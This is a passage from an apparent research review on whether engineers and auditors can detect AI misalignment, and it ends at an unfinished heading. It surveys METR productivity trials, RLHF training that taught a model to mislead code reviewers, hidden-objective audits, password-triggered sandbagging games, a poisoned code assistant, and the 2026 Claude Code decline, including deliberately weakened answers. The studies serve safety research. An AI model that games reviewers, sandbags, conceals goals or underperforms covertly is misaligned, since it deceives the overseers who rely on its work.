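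Li and colleagues checked whether participants had adopted the AI's code by comparing it with the code they submitted, rather than by asking them. They counted identical lines and used a plagiarism detector that matches code with the same structure even when the variable names differ. They measured expertise by combining years of programming, years of JavaScript, familiarity with the kind of problem, and self-rated skill.

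People used more of the AI's code when it had comments, whatever their expertise. Li and colleagues had expected comments to matter less to experts, who should be able to follow code without them.

But every solution in the experiment was correct, so a programmer who copied one without reading it got the same result as one who checked each line. The experiment therefore cannot show whether experts are better at spotting bad code. Using comments to understand correct code faster would not be a problem for an expert, but relying on them when the code is wrong would be, because comments do not affect what a program does.

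Two other features of the design could have hidden an effect of expertise. The median participant had programmed for three years and only a quarter had more than five, so few were experts like the developers in METR's trial, described below. The measure of adoption also counts any similarity to the AI's code, whatever its source, so an expert who had already written the standard solution on her own would score as having adopted much of the AI's code even if she had ignored it.

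### More trust, but less agreement

If comments make people more willing to use AI-written code, explanations might make them more willing to follow AI advice. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 people who knew Python, about half of them working software developers. Each person reviewed nine real pull requests from a public collection of algorithms, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it.

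For three of the pull requests, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons, usually seven or eight short comments. For the rest, they saw the recommendation and the reasons, and parts of the code were highlighted. Pointing at a highlighted part brought up a longer explanation of how it had affected the recommendation. After each group of three, participants rated their trust on a scale from one to five.

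| What participants saw | Average trust | Decisions that matched the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Participants said they trusted the AI most when it gave detailed explanations, but they followed its recommendations most often when it gave brief reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations make an AI look credible but also give people more to object to. All the participants who commented that they disagreed with the AI's reasoning, or were unsure about it, had seen the detailed explanations. One participant wrote, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it", and accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting.

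The project's maintainers had also rejected the change, so what looks like good critical reading counted as a mistake. The researchers used only recommendations that matched the project's actual decisions, which meant that anyone who overruled the AI also disagreed with the maintainers. Judged against those decisions, the detailed explanations led to more mistakes than the brief reasons did. The experiment did not test whether explanations would help a reviewer catch a bad recommendation, which is the more important use for them. Gao and colleagues propose testing that next.

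The split between trust and behaviour is also less certain than the averages suggest. Brief and detailed explanations did not differ significantly in their effect on either trust or agreement. The only significant differences were that detailed explanations produced more trust than none, and brief explanations produced more agreement than none. A programming mistake also paired some pull requests with some kinds of explanation more often than intended, so part of the difference may come from the pull requests.

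Gao and colleagues compared people by job, programming experience and AI experience, and found no consistent pattern, but with only 34 participants they could have missed quite large differences. The study is best read as a warning about measurement, because a researcher who had only asked about trust would have recommended detailed explanations, while one who had only counted decisions would have recommended brief ones.

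### How developers estimated their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their own work with measured times. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, most with over a decade of experience. They had worked on the projects in the study for five years on average, and the projects typically had more than a million lines of code.

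The developers listed real tasks from their projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They recorded their screens and reported their own times.

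The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time for a task by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After the study, they still believed that it had cut the time by 20%.

The models in this trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now. The trial is still useful because it shows how little the developers' belief changed after weeks of experience that contradicted it.

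The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. Outside economists and machine learning experts, who had a detailed description of the study, did worse, predicting that AI would save 39% and 38% of the time, respectively.

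The difference between the two kinds of estimate fits Kahneman and Klein's account of when people learn from experience. A developer who expects a task to take an hour finds out the same day whether it did, but she never finds out how long it would have taken without AI, because she does it only once. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and the tasks varied enough in size that a 19% effect is hard to notice. Even with all 246 tasks, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown.

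So no developer could have worked out the slowdown from her own tasks, but those tasks also gave her no good reason to believe in a 20% speed-up. Someone who learned well from weak evidence would have finished the study unsure. Some developers may have been unsure, but the researchers asked only for an estimate, not for how confident they were in it.

The developers may have judged speed by effort, in which case easier work could feel faster even when it took longer. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were trading speed for ease and found the evidence unclear.

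The mistaken belief probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers could have stopped using AI whenever they thought it was slowing them down, and the researchers list overoptimism among the likely causes. Developers who had used Cursor before the study were slowed down by a similar amount to those who had not, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

These results are consistent with the prediction that experience raises confidence without raising accuracy where feedback is poor, but they test it only partially because the trial had no group of less experienced developers for comparison. The trial does show that these 16 developers made a persistent error about a new tool despite their long careers in software.

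### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to save time, though the confidence intervals for both returning and new developers include no effect. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

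METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people less willing to work without AI.

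Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five. Overall it would save 45%, but if she submits only the first five, the experiment will measure 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Some participants also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

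These developers' reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence of how much time it saved them, though they may well have been right about it. Developers in the first trial also believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. A developer who does everything with AI also can't compare her work with and without it, which is the only way to find out whether she is right. As the tools seem better, fewer people are willing to make that comparison, so METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments to persuade them.

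### Errors that did not depend on the reviewer

None of these experiments included an AI system that was trying to get bad work past a reviewer. Li and colleagues used only correct solutions, and Gao and colleagues used only recommendations that agreed with the project's decision. Singh and colleagues included incorrect revisions, but these were ordinary errors, not tailored to the reviewer. Only Iannone and colleagues deliberately deceived participants about authorship, telling them that a human had written half of the patches.

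This limits what we can learn from the results about misalignment, because ordinary bugs occur wherever the programmer or the model happened to make a mistake, whereas a strategic system would put its errors where reviewers were least likely to find them. Suppose that reviewers reject 70% of incorrect revisions in simple code and 50% in complex code. If the incorrect revisions are split evenly between the two, reviewers will reject 60% of them. If they are all in complex code, reviewers will reject only 50%, even though their ability to review either kind of code hasn't changed.

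This could happen without the model planning it. If developers train a model on reviewers' approval, and reviewers approve incorrect code more often when it is complex, training will tend to reinforce complex, incorrect code. Reviewers would then do worse against that model than their success rate on ordinary bugs suggests. Measuring the difference would require a model trained to persuade its evaluators, and none of these experiments used one.

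Participants in the experiments decided what to do with the code, but they were also never asked what had caused an error. A reviewer who rejects an incorrect revision gets the same score whether she thinks the error is a slip or sabotage. The cause hardly matters for that decision, since the code is wrong either way, but it matters for what she does next. A slip calls for a correction, while sabotage is a reason to recheck everything else the agent has written.

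## Tests in which experts search for misbehaviour known to be there

Some researchers build or choose a system whose misbehaviour they already know about, then ask people to find the misbehaviour. These studies come closest to measuring whether experts can recognise misalignment, because the researchers can count what people miss. They can also count false alarms, but only if they include harmless systems.

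### Programs trained to pass a quick check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder for reviewers to catch. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs that the same model had written before and after training. The programs covered 250 problems. The students had ten minutes to decide whether each program solved its problem, and could write tests and run the code. They did not know which version of the model had written which program.

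The researchers had too few human ratings of code to train on, so they used test results to approximate them. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, even if it failed harder ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
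| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after it was trained, although the training hardly changed how many were correct. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes than before. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a student wrote.

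The design stance is enough to explain this, because the training rewarded programs for passing the kind of simple test that the students relied on. This is reward hacking that also fools human reviewers. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

The model was small and is now long out of date, and ten students are a small sample. An earlier team had detected bad code almost perfectly in a deliberately sabotaged model by reading the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model, where nobody had planted the misbehaviour, and it did little better than guessing. Success at finding planted misbehaviour may therefore not carry over to unintended misbehaviour.

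### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose objective they did not know. The model had learned to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, because they had to identify a particular objective and could not succeed just by being suspicious. But four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. If every team had the same chance of succeeding, this result would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the result may depend on how that objective affected the model's behaviour.

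Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore had AI agents investigate the same model (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for an AI investigator to examine.

One of their tools builds on a technique from Marks and colleagues' exercise. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. Across all the models,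 the tool raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 53.2%.

These figures describe an AI investigator, but human experts could make some of the same mistakes. The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it read summaries of one model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and mistook this for a habit of agreeing with users. Another tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. An engineer who gets a confession from an agent should therefore consider that it may be false.

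Anthropic has also had a human auditor and an AI agent work together to pick out three saboteurs from five models. Such a test can show whether the combination works, but not how much the person contributed.

### Inability mistaken for sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. For instance, a model might do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and its developers might then release it with too few safeguards. Sandbagging is hard to recognise because a model that is holding back and a model that lacks the ability both give wrong answers.

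In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists could tell models that deliberately underperformed from harmless ones. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Unlike Marks and colleagues, they included harmless models so they could count false alarms.

One group, the red team, prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. The sandbaggers did at least ten percentage points better on some test when their input contained a secret password, so the organisers knew that these models could do better than they did without it. The blue team, three or four specialists who did not know the password or which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to investigate, then another 80 in a second phase with additional methods. To be counted as correct, they had to put the probability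 of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and at 50% or less for a harmless model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
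| Yew | Harmless, and weaker than it looked | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the specialists judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only one fit to deploy. They correctly identified Oak as a sandbagger, but were more confident that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it was not, than on the security test, where it was.

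Yew is the clearest case of inability mistaken for intent. It was a copy of a small public model, padded with extra layers that did nothing, so that it appeared much larger. The specialists expected a model of that size to do better, and they became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. They had the original small model as a trusted reference, but the rules did not allow them to work out which model Yew came from.

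The specialists made the opposite mistake with Cedar. One task was to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar answered 8, while a genuinely weaker model answered 6. Both miscounted in a similar way, so a specialist reading Cedar's answer had little reason to suspect anything.

The investigation also shows how easily an observer who takes the intentional stance can explain away contrary evidence. One of the AI agents that helped the specialists read transcripts examined Baobab's results on a science test. Baobab had scored 49.9%, well above the reference model's 30%. The agent took a score so close to 50% as a possible sign that Baobab was trying to look neither weak nor strong.

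In an easier trial game with five other models, the same team had caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The harmless models in the trial had no odd habits. The team's false alarms therefore seem to have depended heavily on how strange the harmless models looked, and ordinary language models often look strange.

These samples are too small to support a general error rate. Tossing a coin for each of five models would give one or no correct answers about 19% of the time, so the first phase does not prove that the specialists did worse than guessing. The scoring rules also probably led them to state higher probabilities than they believed. It is safer to conclude that they could not reliably tell sandbagging from inability, even with weeks to work.

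The experts had better evidence than the evidence they relied on. A tool that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity gave consistently raised readings for Cedar, but they did not trust it because it also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. This fits the prediction that inspecting a model's internals helps experts only if they can also tell when a reading is reliable.

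In the second phase, the specialists could train each model briefly on one correctly solved example. Cedar's scores then rose sharply on several tests, which convinced the specialists that it had been holding back. But Baobab, which was harmless, also improved by ten points on one test. The specialists ran out of time to try the method on Yew, or on the kind of task where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that the method would have corrected both verdicts.

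### Comparing levels and kinds of expertise

The more recent *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared people of different ability, which Wen and colleagues did not do. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Planted defects found and fixed |
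|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that knowing how to program helped, and that regular use of agents was no substitute for it. But the groups at either end were very small, and the defects were ordinary faults. The experiment therefore supports the view that skilled programmers find more bugs, but it doesn't show that they would be better at recognising when an AI is acting strategically.

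Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked non-specialists whether an AI assistant's behaviour in each transcript was suspicious. They used three collections, each containing both control transcripts and deceptive ones, in which the assistant really was working against someone, and took the majority verdict of several raters. The last column below gives the approximate score for calling every transcript suspicious, based on the make-up of each full collection.

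| What the deceptive assistants did | Majority verdict correct | Always answering "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Steered a user towards a hidden goal, such as opening a suspicious link | 83.3% | 64% |
| Argued for false answers | 73.3% | 67% |
| Carried out a harmful side task while doing legitimate work | 42.2% | 67% |

The raters did well only on the first collection of transcripts. The third most closely resembles what an engineer sees when supervising an agent, and the raters would have scored far better on it by treating every transcript as suspicious. They tended to notice signs familiar from everyday fraud. An AI model was better than the raters at detecting sabotage buried in routine operations. An engineer's knowledge might also help there, but no engineers judged the same transcripts.

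The answer key for the third collection is also open to question. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as harmless if the agent completed its legitimate task but not the harmful one, so a failed attempt at harm would have counted as harmless, and a rater who noticed it would have been marked wrong.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers who used coding agents daily looked for reward hacking in AI-generated records of agents' work. They agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The finished collection has 517 records, of which 249 are harmless.

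Close agreement suggests that experienced engineers share an idea of what reward hacking looks like, but they could all be wrong, since three people with similar training can make the same mistake. The researchers also removed records that the engineers rejected. Rejections were more common for the more subjective kinds of reward hacking, so the remaining cases are probably clearer than those an engineer would meet at work.

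Nobody has yet given the same cases to ordinary programmers, security specialists and AI safety researchers. Comparing results between these studies cannot show how the groups differ, because the cases vary even more than the participants do.

### The effect of being told to look

The specialists in the auditing games knew that some of the models might be misbehaving, but an engineer at work usually has no such warning. If an auditor expects two models in five to be sandbagging, the proportion in the trial game, evidence five times as likely under sandbagging as under innocent explanations raises the odds from 2:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. Evidence of the same strength raised the engineer's estimate in the earlier example from 1% to only about 5%.

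Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much a warning can matter. All the participants knew from the start that the supplied checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had really performed. They found and fixed 27.8% of the planted defects before this feedback and 51.4% afterwards. One participant said that an unexpected failure "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

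After the feedback, people were better at recognising what their checks revealed, but they did not check more often. In both rounds, they went beyond the required check in about 91% of the tasks with a hidden defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Participants' alertness may also have worn off quickly after they saw an obvious failure. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after the failure, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence.

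Suspicion had different effects in the two kinds of test. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to find and repair a particular defect, so suspicion could help them only by improving their search. The blue team could act on suspicion just by stating a higher probability, and they gave most of their high probabilities to harmless models. Telling engineers to be more suspicious will therefore probably work better if they must also say what evidence would change their minds.

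Because participants knew to look for misbehaviour, these tests probably overstate how often engineers would raise false alarms in everyday work and understate how often they would miss misalignment. The comparison is complicated because the red team designed its sandbagging models to escape detection, and Taylor and colleagues point out that these may be harder to find than models that learn to sandbag by accident. For example, a model that has to reason its way to sandbagging might reveal the plan in its visible reasoning.

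An older experiment, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), tested deliberate sabotage in conditions closer to ordinary work. Thirty professional developers completed programming tasks in a laboratory, some using an AI tool that generated whole pieces of code and had been tampered with to suggest insecure code. Between 70% and 100% of the developers using this tool produced vulnerable code, depending on the task. The researchers attribute this partly to developers overlooking the possibility of tampering. Developers also write insecure code without any help, so the tampering may not explain every failure.

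That experiment measured whether the finished code was safe. Researchers could test whether engineers recognise misalignment unprompted by mixing a few known cases with many ordinary faults and asking only what went wrong in each. An engineer who answered "the agent hid the failure" would have thought of that explanation herself, and researchers could check her answers on the ordinary faults to see whether she also gave it where it was wrong.

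## Ordinary faults that users took for laziness or intent

Engineers seldom learn for certain why an agent misbehaved, but some did in April 2026, when Anthropic published the causes of a decline in Claude Code that users had complained about for weeks. Many users had already posted their own explanations, which can be compared with the company's findings.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who filed it on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude now ignored instructions, did the opposite of what users asked and claimed to have finished work when it had not. She included an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are an agent's requests to read a file, run a command or make an edit. benvanik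 (2026) published the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and said that Claude had produced it from his logs.

### Less reasoning and less reading

Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning in March, but each block of reasoning still carried a coded signature. In 7,146 blocks where the text was available, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the text, so signatures could be used to estimate the length of hidden reasoning. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters around the start of February to about 720 late in the month, a fall of 67%, and Claude's working habits changed as well.

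| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis's own estimates don't support the link it drew between the decline and the hiding of the reasoning. Claude Code hid 1.5% of the reasoning on 5 March and all of it from 12 March, after most of the decline had already happened. The typical block of reasoning was about 560 characters long in the first days of March and about 600 once all of it was hidden.

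The baseline is also weak. Claude had deleted most of benvanik's January logs, and the first period in the table contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last. Within that first period, the number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 one week to 6.3 the next, so this ratio may depend heavily on the task. The work also changed in early March, when benvanik went from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across ten projects.

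He had also written a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and told Claude to continue. It fired 173 times from 8 March and never before, but this contrast is weak evidence because he wrote the script in response to the decline, and it could not have fired before he installed it. The script also treated "existing bug" as an excuse, on the assumption that Claude must have caused any failure it found, so an agent that truthfully reported an older fault would have triggered it.

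### The reply from the head of Claude Code

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the issue tracker and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the hiding affected only the display, not the reasoning. He pointed to two other changes, both of which users could reverse. Claude Code had adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. It had then lowered its default effort setting to medium on 3 March.

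Cherny also suggested that Claude had found no reasoning in the stored transcripts and wrongly concluded that none had taken place. Claude may have made that mistake about March, but the reasoning was still fully visible in February, when its estimated length fell by 67%.

In the same discussion, a user called noxa, who said he had written the report, replied that he had already set effort to maximum and turned off adaptive thinking. If he had worked that way since January, neither of Cherny's changes could explain his logs. But he did not say when he chose these settings, and he may have done so only after the work got worse.

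Another user gave Cherny the identifiers of five sessions in which Claude had made up a software version number, part of a code identifier and a list of packages. Cherny reported that effort had been high throughout, but that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented things. It had been correct on the turns with deep reasoning. This suggests that the model invented things because it answered too fast, though an engineer who saw only the false version number might have called it a bluff. Cherny recommended turning adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. One person reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the sessions soon had similar failures with it off.

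### The bug that discarded reasoning

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April, named three causes:

- Claude Code used a lower default effort setting from 4 March to 7 April. (Cherny had dated the change to 3 March.)
- A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. In one of the company's evaluations, this lowered scores by 3%.

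The bug in the middle of this list best shows how a coding error can look like a character flaw.

1. The conversation that the harness resends with each call normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which lets the model see why it made its earlier edits.
2. To avoid repeating work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of recent input, called a cache, and delete it after a period of inactivity.
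3. When a user returns after more than an hour, the servers have to process the whole conversation again. To make this cheaper, Anthropic's engineers had the harness drop old reasoning from the conversation at that point.
4. The harness should have done this once and then gone back to sending all the reasoning. Instead, every later request in that session told the servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the rest.
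5. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the harness treated it as a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step.

The conversation kept Claude's edits but not its reasons for them. Suppose Claude finds that another program calls a function by its old name, so it keeps the old function and adds a new one beside it. Two turns later, the conversation contains both functions but no reason for having two. Claude may delete the old one as a duplicate or search for its callers again. The user watched it work this out ten minutes earlier, so it seems forgetful or lazy to her. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The shortened requests also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

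This explanation predicts trouble in sessions that have been idle for more than an hour, regardless of who is watching or what is at stake. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) writes that when he read the postmortem he had 11 sessions that he had left for an hour or more, and he estimates that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A programmer who always started new sessions would never have encountered the bug and could honestly have reported no problem.

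The evidence for this bug was in the requests that the harness sent, so nobody could have found it by considering Claude's motives. Benvanik had set up a program to inspect the traffic between Claude Code and the servers, but he used it on the responses, to confirm that they contained no reasoning text.

### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the problem

Anthropic's engineers could read the harness's source code and run the model under any conditions they liked, but they were slow to find the faults. They began investigating complaints in early March and at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither their own use of the product nor their evaluations reproduced the problems.

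Two unrelated changes made the bug that discarded reasoning harder to find. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other was a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

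A failure that experts cannot reproduce is easy to doubt. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

Some doubt was reasonable, because users also complain when nothing has changed. The Decoder reported that in 2024 Anthropic looked into similar complaints about an earlier model, found no widespread problem and confirmed that it had not changed the model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation as another explanation, since users notice flaws more once a tool stops seeming magical.

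Some of the evidence against Claude was also poor. In April 2026 a widely shared benchmark result showed Opus 4.6 falling from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, objected that the earlier test had six tasks and the later one 30, VentureBeat reports. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

### Noticing, dating and explaining the decline

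| | Noticed a real change? | Dated it correctly? | Explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurenzo and benvanik | Yes, and they measured it | Partly. Their decline starts in mid-February, before any fault that Anthropic has confirmed | Mostly not. They blamed the hiding of reasoning, though they were right that Claude Code was reasoning less by default |
| Cherny in early April | Partly. He acknowledged changed settings but no fault | Yes, for those settings | Partly. He missed the bug, which was active when he replied |
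| Anthropic's postmortem | Yes, but weeks after the first complaints | Yes, for all three causes | Yes from 4 March onwards, but it says nothing about February |

Most of the decline Laurenzo documented happened before any of the three faults in the postmortem, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) observes that the symptoms she reported align closely with them. The lower effort setting arrived on 4 March, when the number of files read for each edit had already fallen from 6.6 to below 3. Her data end on 1 April, so the bug can have affected only the last week, and the instruction to write less came too late to affect them.

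Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible cause of the February decline, since it let the model choose to reason less. But Claude Code also began using a new model, Opus 4.6, that month. The logs start on 30 January, so the earliest sessions must have run on an older model, and part of the decline may just be the difference between the two. Benvanik's tasks may also have changed. The published figures can't separate these explanations because they overlap in time. To separate them, someone would have to test both models on the same tasks, with adaptive thinking on and off.

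### Claude's apologies as evidence

The analysis has a section on what it calls self-admitted failures. In one, Claude told benvanik that its work had been "lazy and wrong" and that it had been trying to dodge a problem instead of fixing it. Such admissions rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand tool calls. The analysis describes them as unprompted, but also says they came after the user had pointed out the error, and all three of its examples begin with "You're right".

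Correcting Claude makes such admissions more likely, and over the same period benvanik's interruptions rose about twelvefold while the admissions rose only fivefold. The admissions could have become more common because he was correcting Claude more, so they are better evidence of his frustration than of Claude's motives.

The report closes with a note in which Claude asks Anthropic to give back its ability to think, but also says it cannot tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. Claude also did the report's analysis, and some of it is careless. For example, it names 5 p.m. as the hour with the shortest reasoning, at 423 characters, but ranks 7 p.m. second, at 373. It also counts 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the servers, although each prompt should need at least one request. The February log is therefore probably incomplete, which undermines the claim that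 requests rose 80-fold in March.

Both sides of the argument used Claude in this way. Axios reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude whether Anthropic had secretly weakened it, and Claude answered that the most extreme version of that story was overstated. Its answer may have been fair, but a model has no special access to its developer's decisions.

### Suspicion of the model and suspicion of the company

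Words such as "lazy" and "dodging" suggest that users suspected the model of acting deliberately, and a few did. The Hacker News user koverstreet reported that Claude rushed to finish even on high effort. He compared it with a smaller model that spotted problems Claude ignored, and concluded that Claude understood these problems but avoided them because its training had pushed it too hard towards getting things done. If he was right, this was a mild form of misalignment, since the model put finishing the task ahead of what the user wanted. But the bug was active when he wrote and could have affected his sessions at any effort setting, and nobody has published a test that would distinguish the two explanations.

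Laurenzo and benvanik used similar language, but they suspected Anthropic of intent rather than the model. They attributed the dodging to too little reasoning, a design-stance explanation. In noxa's view, Anthropic was rationing the model's reasoning and had hidden it "so no one could notice". He put the reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth, but the estimate in his own report was about a quarter.

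Anthropic had a plausible motive to ration reasoning, because demand was outrunning its computing power. On 26 March, the day the bug arrived, it openly tightened usage limits at peak hours. But the evidence that it rationed reasoning by time of day is weak. The analysis tested whether Claude reasoned least during American working hours, and found that after 8 March it reasoned slightly more during those hours than at other times. It still concluded that Anthropic must be rationing by load, because reasoning length now varied more from hour to hour. That extra variation comes from two night-time hours with only 13 and 50 samples. Without them, the longest hourly figure is about 2.6 times the shortest, the same ratio as before the reasoning was hidden.

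Anthropic's critics were right on one point, that the company lowered the default effort on purpose. It did so after its own tests had shown slightly worse results for much less waiting. It announced the change in its list of changes and in a notice inside the product, although some users missed the notice. Anthropic says in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true even if it chooses to make a product built on those models worse.

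Less than two months later, Anthropic did covertly weaken some of a model's answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately worse help when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

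An engineer might have taken such an answer for inability, or for sandbagging by the model of its own accord. The answer was intentional, but the intent was the company's rather than the model's. Bad work can therefore result from a provider's choice as well as from an ordinary fault or a misaligned model. That calls for a different response, since neither fixing the harness nor monitoring the model more closely would help.

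The April dispute is also a counterexample to the prediction that experts will suspect a bug first, because some very experienced users suspected the company's motives instead. They were used to reading the code they debugged, but here they couldn't see the model or most of the decisions behind it. But people with a grievance are more likely to post, so the discussion doesn't show what most experienced users thought.

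### Three server faults in 2025

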